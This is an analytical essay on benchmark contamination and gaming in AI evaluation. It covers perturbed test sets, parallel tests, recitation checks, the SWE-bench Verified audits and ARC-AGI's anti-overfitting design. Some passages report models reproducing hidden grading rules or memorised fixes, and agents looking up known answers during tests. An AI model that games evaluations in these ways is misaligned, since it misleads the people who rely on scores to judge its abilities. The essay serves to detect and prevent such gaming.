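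A model that has not trained on a benchmark's training set is also at a disadvantage. Some researchers therefore train every model on the same material before testing it, which they call "train-before-test". According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, results on reasoning tasks then depend heavily on the choice of material. A benchmark's official training data may also be unsuitable. For example, MMLU's training data focuses on reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge.

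Gaming is hardest to judge when a lab builds thousands of practice environments for a whole class of tasks, such as office work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares the wording and meaning of 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with those of 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. Such a comparison can find copies, but it can't show whether the practice tasks share a benchmark's peculiarities. For example, both might always have complete instructions and results that are easy to verify, which is rarely true of office work.

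Preparation for a benchmark counts as learning to the extent that it also improves performance on the other tasks the score is meant to represent, including tasks nobody used in the preparation. The same training can therefore be learning when the score is used to support a narrow claim about capability and gaming when it is used to support a broad one.

One could object that broad enough preparation is itself general ability. If a system does well on every kind of task that people need, it seems pointless to say that it has only practised and lacks the real ability. People also acquire their abilities through years of preparation. In a small supporting example from Gallego, Opus 4.7 wrote a separate route for each of the three announced variants of a cryptography task and tuned them all equally well. Its improvement carried over to the held-out test.

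This is a good argument when the class of tasks is closed. If a program will only be given three variants, handling all three is enough. Most jobs are more open, because new software, rules and customers keep arriving. A system trained on every task on this year's list may fail at next year's, and Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn those new tasks efficiently.

Broad practice might also produce that ability to learn, and existing evidence doesn't rule this out. Spiesberger and colleagues trained on at most a few hundred questions from one benchmark at a time, so their results are weak evidence about training on thousands of varied environments. A lab could test this by doubling the number of environments while leaving out certain kinds of task. If performance on the omitted kinds also rose, the training would have produced something more general than extra practised skills.

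## Checking whether a high score reflects real ability

Most evaluators have only the finished model and its published score. They can't inspect the training data or watch the developer choose among versions, so they must run further tests to find out how much of the score reflects ability.

The checks they use share one idea. If a model can do what a test requires, its score should survive any change that leaves those requirements the same. A child who can work out how many apples Anna has left after eating 5 of her 12 can also work out how many pears Omar has left after eating 6 of his 14. If a model does much worse after such a change, part of its old score probably came from something other than the ability. This conclusion depends on four premises:

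1. The new items are as hard as the old ones for a test-taker who has seen neither.
2. The model has not met the new items.
3. The harness, settings and grader are the same for both sets.
4. The gap is too large to be chance.

The assumption that the new questions are as difficult as the original ones causes the most problems, because new questions can be harder in ways their writers don't notice. A model's score then drops even if its original score reflected real ability, so the original score looks gamed. If the new questions are easier, or the model has also been exposed to them before, a gamed score can pass the check.

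### A drop from 90% to 80%

Suppose that a model scores 90% on 200 old questions and 80% on 200 new ones. The standard error of the gap combines the uncertainty of both scores:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = √0.00125 ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

The 10-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors. If the model were equally accurate on both kinds of question, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 3 to 17 points.

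The model is therefore almost certainly worse at the new questions, but the calculation doesn't explain why. It may have memorised some of the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. A comparison model can help to separate these explanations if its training data predates the old questions:

| | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under suspicion | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
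| Comparison model, if the sets are equally hard | 85% | 85% | None |
| Comparison model, if the new set is harder | 85% | 72% | 13 points |

If the comparison model scores 85% on both sets, there is still reason to suspect that the high score doesn't reflect real ability. If the comparison model's score drops to 72% on the second set, that set's harder questions are enough to explain the whole gap.

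The comparison model should be about as able as the model under suspicion, because the same increase in difficulty can lower their scores by different amounts if their abilities differ. An increase that lowers one model from 90% to 80% lowers another from 50% to 31% on the S-shaped curve of item response theory. A model that can solve almost nothing would score about the same on both sets even if the new one were much harder.

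Comparing the two models also adds uncertainty. If the comparison model scores 85% on both sets, the difference between the two models' drops is 10 points, with a standard error of about 5, assuming their errors are unrelated. That difference is barely large enough to rule out chance. The standard error shrinks if both models tend to miss the same questions or if the evaluator uses more questions.

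Human testers who have seen neither set can serve the same purpose. But people and models find different things hard. Longer numbers, for example, make little difference to a person with a calculator but may be harder for a model without one. The safest check therefore uses both people and a comparison model.

### Changing the names and numbers

The easiest way to get new questions is to alter old ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 word problems from GSM8K. They replaced the names and numbers in each problem with blanks and set rules for filling them in, such as that a division must give a whole number. Filling in each problem 50 times produced 5,000 questions, which they treated as 50 tests of 100 questions each.

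Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had been in the training data, and hypothesised that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training instead of reasoning logically.

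They also found it striking that one model's scores on the 50 tests could differ by more than 12 points. But luck alone typically shifts the score of a model that gets about 80% right by around 4 points on a 100-question test, so a 12-point gap between the best and worst of 50 scores is not surprising.

A further experiment added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Two models subtracted those five from the total. Across the models, such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 points. The drop is weak evidence of memorisation, because the model now also has to decide what is irrelevant. A reader could also reasonably assume that the question mentions the small kiwis for a reason.

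Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models. A model that misunderstands a problem may fail most of its 50 variants, so the variants are not independent pieces of evidence. They therefore used a statistical model that gives each problem template its own difficulty, and resampled whole templates to estimate the uncertainty. Performance changed significantly for only eight of the 20 models.

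They also found that the premise of equal difficulty was false. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers in a similar range, but the variants contained larger ones. To measure the effect, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a number load:

γ = log₁₀(n₁) + log₁₀(n₂) + …

Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the whole numbers written as digits in the question. A question with the numbers 44 and 58 has a load of about 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 has about 5.4. Allowing for this load removed the significant effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight affected models, the effect also stopped being significant under all four other prompt formats the researchers tried.

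These results undermine the general claim that models can't reason, but they don't show that every model is free of contamination. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected.

Researchers now apply the same method to programming. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a replication with two current models:

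| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

The drops are large, and they matter to a customer who wants slightly unusual software. But both models' scores fell by similar amounts, which would also happen if the tasks had become harder. Testing a model that had never been exposed to DeepSWE, or having programmers try both versions, would help show whether difficulty explains the drops.

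Altered questions also can't detect that a model has been trained on a template. Such a model can solve every variant of the template, so it will pass the check even if it can't solve other problems of the same general kind.

### Writing a parallel test

A parallel test consists of new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built one for GSM8K, called GSM1k. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. Others then solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any whose answers disagreed. After a further quality check, 1,375 remained. The team dropped some of those because their answers tended to be larger than GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

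Zhang and colleagues tested the premise of equal difficulty in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes for each set. On average, people solved 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.
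- They tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, and found little difference between the sets. This is the weakest of the three checks, because both models can solve very few such problems.

Some models, including most of the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of it.

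A model can have real ability even if its score drops on new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them. A model may also show no drop despite contaminated training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflation, and it seems unlikely that the company filtered the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers. If so, contamination makes its score only slightly less accurate as a measure of ability.

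Parallel tests are expensive and don't stay new for long. To test commercial models, the researchers had to send the problems to the companies' servers, so they held a few back in case the rest leaked. A parallel test also can't detect practice at the original format, because it uses the same format.

### Questions from before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting training data. Evaluators can therefore compare its scores on questions from before and after the cutoff. LiveCodeBench collects dated problems from programming contests for this purpose. LiveBench regularly adds questions, many of them based on recent competitions, papers and news.

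A drop after the cutoff suggests memorisation, but contests can also become harder. The best comparison is a model whose cutoff came before both groups of questions, as in this invented example:

| Model | Training data ends | Problems from January to May | Problems from July to November |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | June | 60% | 45% |
| B | Previous December | 50% | 49% |

Model B had not been trained on either group and scored about the same on both, so model A's 15-point drop probably reflects exposure to the earlier problems rather than a difference in difficulty. A model with a cutoff in the following January would be a poor comparison because it might have memorised both groups, in which case similar scores would not show that they were equally hard.

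The 2026 study *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* tested twenty models on questions about company annual reports. The benchmark's creator had kept it private until its release in late 2025. The study compared models with different training cutoffs to check whether the benchmark had leaked into training data since then.

The method depends on accurate cutoff dates. A developer may add newer material in later stages of training, or state the date only roughly. The answer to a new question may also have been available before the cutoff. A company's annual report is usually public, so a model may know a figure from it without having seen the question. New contest problems often reuse old ideas, and practice with those ideas will raise scores on problems from before and after the cutoff.

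### Searching for memorised text

Developers can search their own training data for test questions by looking for shared strings of words or similar meaning. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small language models, used both methods, removed the matching questions from the benchmarks, and scored the models again. Most scores changed by no more than 2.5 points, and several rose slightly. These results are reassuring only to the extent that the search found the duplicates, and the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested missed most reworded ones.

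Outsiders can't search private training data, but they can check whether a model recites test questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers did this with four base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They then searched the output for other questions from the same test, counting one only if the model had written the complete question, any answer options, and the reference answer.

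ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval and went on to write the next four in order. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble". The table gives the share of three benchmarks that each model recited:

| Base model | HumanEval | GSM8K | OpenBookQA (science) | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
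| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The researchers call the last column the "Anti-Hack" score. It moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it is a poor estimate of ability because it counts every recited question as one the model could not have solved. The published figures allow a better comparison, between the questions ERNIE recited and the rest. ERNIE correctly answered about 92% of the recited questions on GSM8K and about 86% of the others, compared with about 99% and 97% on OpenBookQA. If the other questions were new to the model, memorisation added only a few points.

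Problems that a model didn't recite may still not have been new to it, because the matching rule is strict. ERNIE recited 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with more tests and revised reference solutions. The model had clearly been exposed to far more than 6.1% of those problems. So although recitation can prove exposure, a lack of it doesn't prove that the model never saw the problems. Neither result shows how much the exposure raised the score.

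Researchers check finished assistants for knowledge that the task description doesn't contain. Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands, Kimi K3.1 stated rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests. Its predecessor, K3, never did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which an automatic judge found that K3.1 Pro stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on 1.

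One task asked for four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check. A model might guess some of these ranges from music textbooks. Guessing is a weaker explanation for why K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after Schaeffer and Räuker changed the task to contradict it.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by the safeguards that fail to stop it:

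| Type | What reaches the model | A safeguard that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question itself, perhaps reworded | Searching for shared text, if someone reworded the question |
| Derivative | The document behind the question | Keeping the test private |
| Temporal | The outcome the model is supposed to predict | Searching for shared text |
| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Writing new questions after the cutoff |
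| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Cleaning the training data |

By their account, keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. But the categories are not easy to apply. When two outside coders used them and related questions to judge what published evaluations disclosed, their agreement was low, mostly because they disagreed about when a question applied.

### Comparing a score with the model's other results

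An evaluator can also look for inflated scores without writing or running new questions, by comparing a model's score on a test with the score its results on other benchmarks predict. If they predict 70% and the model scores 90%, something about that test favours the model. The gap may come from gaming or from a real specialisation, such as the Claude models' strength in software repair.

Ho and colleagues applied this idea to the whole field in appendix E of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They compared benchmarks that developers had a reason to optimise for with benchmarks that they did not. A benchmark counted as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had ever published a score on it. The analysis had five steps:

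1. Keep only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because those that developers didn't report tended to be newer and harder.
2. Select the 9 reported and 10 unreported benchmarks with results for the most models.
3. Estimate each model's capability from the reported group and again from the unreported group.
4. Put one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, so that the two estimates use the same scale, and repeat the analysis with different anchors.
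5. Average the differences between the two estimates.

Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers reported. At the rate of 0.55 units a year given by Ho and colleagues, this is 0.22 of a year's progress, or between two and three months, although they call it a sixth of a year. It is also about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. An extra 0.12 units would raise a score of 50% to 53% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and to 59% on one with a slope of 3.

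The difference could easily be due to chance. Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each anchor, and measured how often the random groups differed by as much as the real ones. The resulting p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so they found no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

This result counts against the idea that gaming explains most of the progress on reported benchmarks. It doesn't show that gaming is rare, because 19 benchmarks give little power to detect a modest effect. An average over many models can also hide a few badly inflated scores. And 0.12 units would matter when comparing top models, since the ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another.

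The division into two groups of benchmarks is also crude. A developer may optimise for a benchmark without publishing a score, or publish a score only because its model happens to do well. If developers gamed both groups equally, the difference between them would be zero.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds timing to this kind of comparison by checking whether scores on a benchmark rise after its release by more than would be expected from results on another benchmark. Contamination could cause such a rise, but so could real progress by developers on that kind of task.

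### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI could repair software. Its history shows how several of these problems can occur together. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took problems from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests then check whether the model has fixed the fault without breaking anything else.

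Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had experienced programmers review 1,699 of the problems, with three people per problem. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports the resulting audit. It covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six programmers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

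| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that demand one particular solution | 35.5% | The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests that check for more than the description asks | 18.8% | The description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full 500. If a model could pass none of them without inside knowledge, the highest score it could reach without that knowledge would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that models had reached. The limit might be lower, because the audit didn't cover the problems that o3 solved reliably.

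Faulty tests also make exposure easier to detect, because a model that passes an almost impossible test may be using information it shouldn't have. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the setting.

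To look for memorised solutions more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem over 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the answers and could change its approach, while another model judged how much the target revealed. All three models reproduced details of some problems:

- GPT-5.2 gave the exact repair from a short extract of the description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word.
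- Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the repair when it had only the problem's identification number.

A questioner that knows the answer can reveal it, so OpenAI had another judge check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems each model had memorised, so the audit doesn't show how much exposure raised any score. Some of the knowledge may have come from the software's public code and release notes rather than the benchmark, but this makes little difference to the score because the model already knew the repair either way.

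Tests can also be too easy to pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) created incorrect repairs that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them, strengthening the tests for 251 of the 500 problems. The scores of the top five systems fell by an average of 14.56 points, all of the top 30 changed rank, and the original leader dropped to fifth place. The original scores therefore included some incorrect repairs as well as leaving out some correct ones.

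OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The same kind of questioning found fewer cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended the replacement for less than five months. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by humans had found 200 broken tasks in one review, and programmers had found 249 in another.

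If broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would have been about 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, but by either review's count there were too few of these to account for all the extra passes. The model must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading, either by guessing correctly or because it had been exposed to the answer.

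Models can also look up answers during a test. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, warns that an agent with open access to the internet or to a project's history may look up the known fix instead of working it out. An evaluator can check for this by removing that access and repeating the test. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor describing Cursor's results, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 14 points under such restrictions and GPT-5.5 lost 1.

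No single benchmark has become the standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) grades code quality by whether a project's maintainer would accept the code. DeepSWE produces a wider spread of scores than SWE-bench Pro. In results that VentureBeat reported in May 2026, GPT-5.5 led DeepSWE with 70%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero, compared with 39% on SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat suggested that contamination might have raised some mid-range models' scores on the older benchmark. But DeepSWE is not an equivalent version of SWE-bench Pro, and a harder benchmark would also produce low scores.

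By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached 83.8% on the 89 DeepSWE tasks in the MaxxBench comparison, but its score fell by almost 16 points when the tasks changed.

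## Designing tests that are hard to game

Most checks for a gamed score begin after a developer has published it, but designers can also make a test harder to game from the start. Burnell and colleagues set five conditions for the tasks in their proposed assessment of AI systems. Each task should target a specific ability and stay hidden from developers. An independent party should verify the tasks and results, and the tasks for each faculty should vary in difficulty and format.

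### DeepMind's five conditions

| Condition | Gaming it blocks | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Raising the score through an unrelated strength, such as fluent writing | Practising the few tasks that psychologists use to isolate the ability |
| Held out | Training on the test items | Training on close imitations of them |
| Independently verified | Publishing a lucky run, or the score of a special version | Any preparation before the verifier arrives |
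| Varied in difficulty | Collecting a high score from easy items alone | Practising at every level |
| Varied in format | Learning the tricks of one format | Learning the tricks of all of them |

Testing an ability in several formats reduces the effect of gaming more than it prevents it. Suppose that practice with multiple-choice questions adds 12 points to a model's score on any multiple-choice test and nothing elsewhere. If an evaluator measures reasoning in four formats, one of them multiple-choice, and averages the results, the practice adds only 3 points. It is also easier to detect, because the multiple-choice score stands out from the other three.

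Two of the conditions concern validity more than gaming. Burnell and colleagues want targeted tasks so that evaluators can diagnose a weakness precisely, and tasks that range in difficulty because some are easy for people but hard for AI.

No condition in the table stops a developer from practising on imitations of the test. Verifying held-out items also raises the risk of a leak, since each verifier who reads them could leak them.

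### What the Kaggle contest produced

DeepMind's contest for new tests ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes: $10,000 each for the two best entries on each of the five faculties, and four grand prizes of $25,000 each. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, the contest's premise was that existing benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning.

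One of the winners in the executive functions track was Turn Bench, which its co-designer describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. It is a set of simple turn-based games in which something changes halfway through. In the Farm Games, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the change is to the goal. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a critical mistake, but wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

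In the Battle Games, each side has three creatures, and the player must discover which types beat which. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match-up on its third turn but then retested the inferior ones. By the time it committed to a plan, around turn 13, the game had reversed the relationships between the types.

The mid-game changes make a memorised strategy less useful, and each of the eight variants has 100 scenarios. But anyone can play the games online, so a developer could use them to prepare a model. The human comparison group had five people, far from the representative sample that DeepMind wants. To save money, the Farm Games award a win as soon as the model switches to the right strategy, so a model that switched and then blundered would still pass. The designer acknowledges that Turn Bench does not closely match real use or show that its results hold when the wording changes.

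The same team considered testing metacognition with bets. Suppose a model wins $1 for a right answer, loses $4 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it abstains. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering earns p − 4(1 − p) dollars on average, so it should answer only when *p* is above 80%. A model that puts its confidence at 60% and still answers is not acting on its own estimate. Bets are harder to game than requests for a percentage, because a developer could train a model to state accurate percentages without changing how it acts.

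### How an ARC task works

People have been trying to beat the ARC-AGI benchmarks for longer than most private tests. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Each task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input.

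Here is an invented task with grids of a single row, where each digit stands for a colour and 0 for an empty cell:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 3 0 0 7 0 | 3 3 3 7 0 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 2 0 0 5 | 0 2 2 2 5 |
| Demonstration 3 | 4 0 6 0 0 | 4 4 6 0 0 |
| Test | 0 8 0 1 0 | ? |

After two demonstrations, the rule might be "add two more cells of the first colour". The third demonstration rules this out because it adds only one cell. The first colour spreads to the right until it meets the second, so the answer is 0 8 8 1 0. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, a typical task has three demonstrations, and the test-taker gets two attempts.

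Chollet wanted a test that nobody could prepare for by accumulating knowledge. Every task has its own rule, so a model that had memorised the spreading rule would gain nothing on a task about symmetry or counting shapes. The puzzles also avoid language and facts about the world. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and elementary counting, which children usually have by the age of four.

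ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in a task. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 for the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the series, divides the tasks by who may see them:

- The public tasks show the format and the core knowledge that the test assumes. Developers may train on them.
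- The 120 semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models. ARC Prize doesn't publish them, but it has to send them to the companies' servers, so they could leak.
- The 120 private tasks decide the annual contest. Entries run offline on Kaggle's computers, so the contestants never receive the tasks.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

| Date | Benchmark | System | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
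| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Contest winner | About 20% | Private |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best contest entry | 55.5% | Private |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation | Semi-private |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 24% | Private |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | Semi-private |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 91.25% | Private |

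The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and this remained the main approach for three years. Making language models larger helped little. Even in March 2026, models that answered without reasoning first did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest, partly because entrants trained their models further on each puzzle's demonstrations during the test. OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, then scored higher than every earlier system. OpenAI had trained the tested version on most of the public training tasks, which the rules allowed.

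Human scores depend on who is tested and on which tasks. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which online workers averaged 64% on a set of public tasks.

According to the software company IntuitionLabs, no system had exceeded 5% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. The 2025 contest winner reached 24% at $0.20 per task. Faisal reports that a year later four teams passed 85%, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls his award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Frieder, whose system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, had four mid-range graphics cards and twelve hours.

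Some small systems also did well. One network with 7 million parameters scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Another, with 76,000 parameters, scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1, starting from scratch on each puzzle. In 2026, a model with 76 million parameters reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score. These systems handle grid puzzles and little else, so a moderate score on either benchmark is weak evidence of general intelligence, even without gaming.

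### Overfitting to a test nobody has seen

A model overfits when it learns details of its practice material that don't carry over to new problems. Private test items normally expose this, because a model that has memorised the public tasks will fail the private ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, January 2026) concluded that this protection had weakened, a problem it calls "knowledge-dependent overfitting".

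The private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 2 are new, but they resemble the public ones. A developer can exploit this without seeing any private task:

1. Show a model the public tasks and ask it to write more like them.
2. Have it solve the new tasks, and use a program to check the solutions.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat, if necessary until there are millions of tasks.

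Even if a private task is the only one of its kind among the 120, a model that has practised on millions of puzzles has probably seen a similar one. For example, a model tested on colours that spread to the right until they hit an obstacle may have already practised on colours that spread downwards. It then needs to adapt far less than the test's designers intended.

The 2025 contest winner openly relied on synthetic puzzles, so this strategy can raise scores on private tasks. For commercial models, the published evidence is a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC Prize had sent the model grids of plain digits without mentioning ARC or colours, but 3 is green and 6 is magenta on ARC's website. The model had evidently learned the benchmark's colour code and recognised the puzzles from their format.

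This proves that the model was exposed to ARC material, but not that the exposure raised its score. The code appears in public software and articles, so a model could have picked it up from ordinary web pages. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure the effect or tell whether it was deliberate. They also regard some of the improvement as real, because a model needs some ability to adapt to benefit from practice on puzzles that are only similar. An evaluator could learn more by replacing the ten digits with arbitrary symbols. If the score fell sharply, the model had been relying on familiarity with the format.

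### How ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize responded by changing both the type of test and how the public items relate to the private ones. In ARC-AGI-3's unexplained games, a player has to act to get any evidence, rather than receiving it all at once as in a static puzzle. The games therefore test exploration and the choice of goals as well as reasoning.

The foundation set up its own game studio for this. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and the player uses up to five keys, an undo button and mouse clicks. Several of the studio's rules make preparation harder:

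- Games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge of human culture doesn't help.
- Each game has several mechanics, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught.
- Outsiders see only a four-character code for each game, because a descriptive title could give away the goal.
- Games must differ from existing video games and from one another. The studio checks whether one program could solve two games in half the length of two separate solutions. If the separate programs have 400 and 600 lines and a joint one needs only 500, the games are probably too similar.
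- Random play should almost never succeed. The limit is one win in 10,000 tries, although the easy opening levels can be exceptions. In one public game, the chance of winning the first level at random is 1 in 355.

A trial contest in mid-2025 showed why tests need to guard against luck and brute force. The best entry scored 12.58% on hidden games by learning which actions changed the picture and trying many of them. The final scoring counts actions, so this kind of search gets a low score.

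ARC Prize also reversed the balance between public and private tasks. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The hidden games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. Practising on imitations of the public games should therefore help less.

ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on them proves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. A private test with one official run would not have allowed this.

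Even when the test games are hidden and of a new kind, a company can build thousands of its own games and train on those. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and promises to discount it "to the extent possible", but it can't inspect a company's training data. The scores alone don't show how much of the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 results during 2026 came from wider ability and how much came from practice with similar games.

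### Generated, replaced and unsolved problems

A program can generate new items on demand, for instance by changing the numbers in a word problem. As with the altered GSM8K questions, this protects against leaks but not against training on the template, unless the designer keeps the generator secret and changes it from time to time.

Replacing test questions regularly limits how long leaked ones can inflate scores. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both add new questions for this reason. However, replacement also makes scores harder to compare over time, because 70% on this year's questions may not reflect the same ability as 70% on last year's. Designers can make the scores comparable by keeping some old questions in the new test, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

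Tests also need replacing sooner than they used to. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a system passed 85%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted 21 months at most, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months when models could keep their reasoning between moves. The studio's games take months of design and human testing, so building a test may soon take longer than models need to beat it.

Answers to unsolved research problems can't leak, because nobody has them yet. If a computer can check the proof, the test also needs no trusted grader. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is one example, and Faisal mentions another, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

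Unsolved problems have serious limits as measurements, though. Each can be used only once. Failure is weak evidence of what a system lacks, since the problem may be beyond everyone, and the only human baseline is that people had not solved it. When a mathematician and a model work together, part of the result belongs to the mathematician. Success shows what a system can do in one field with a great deal of computation, which leaves most of its cognitive profile unmeasured.

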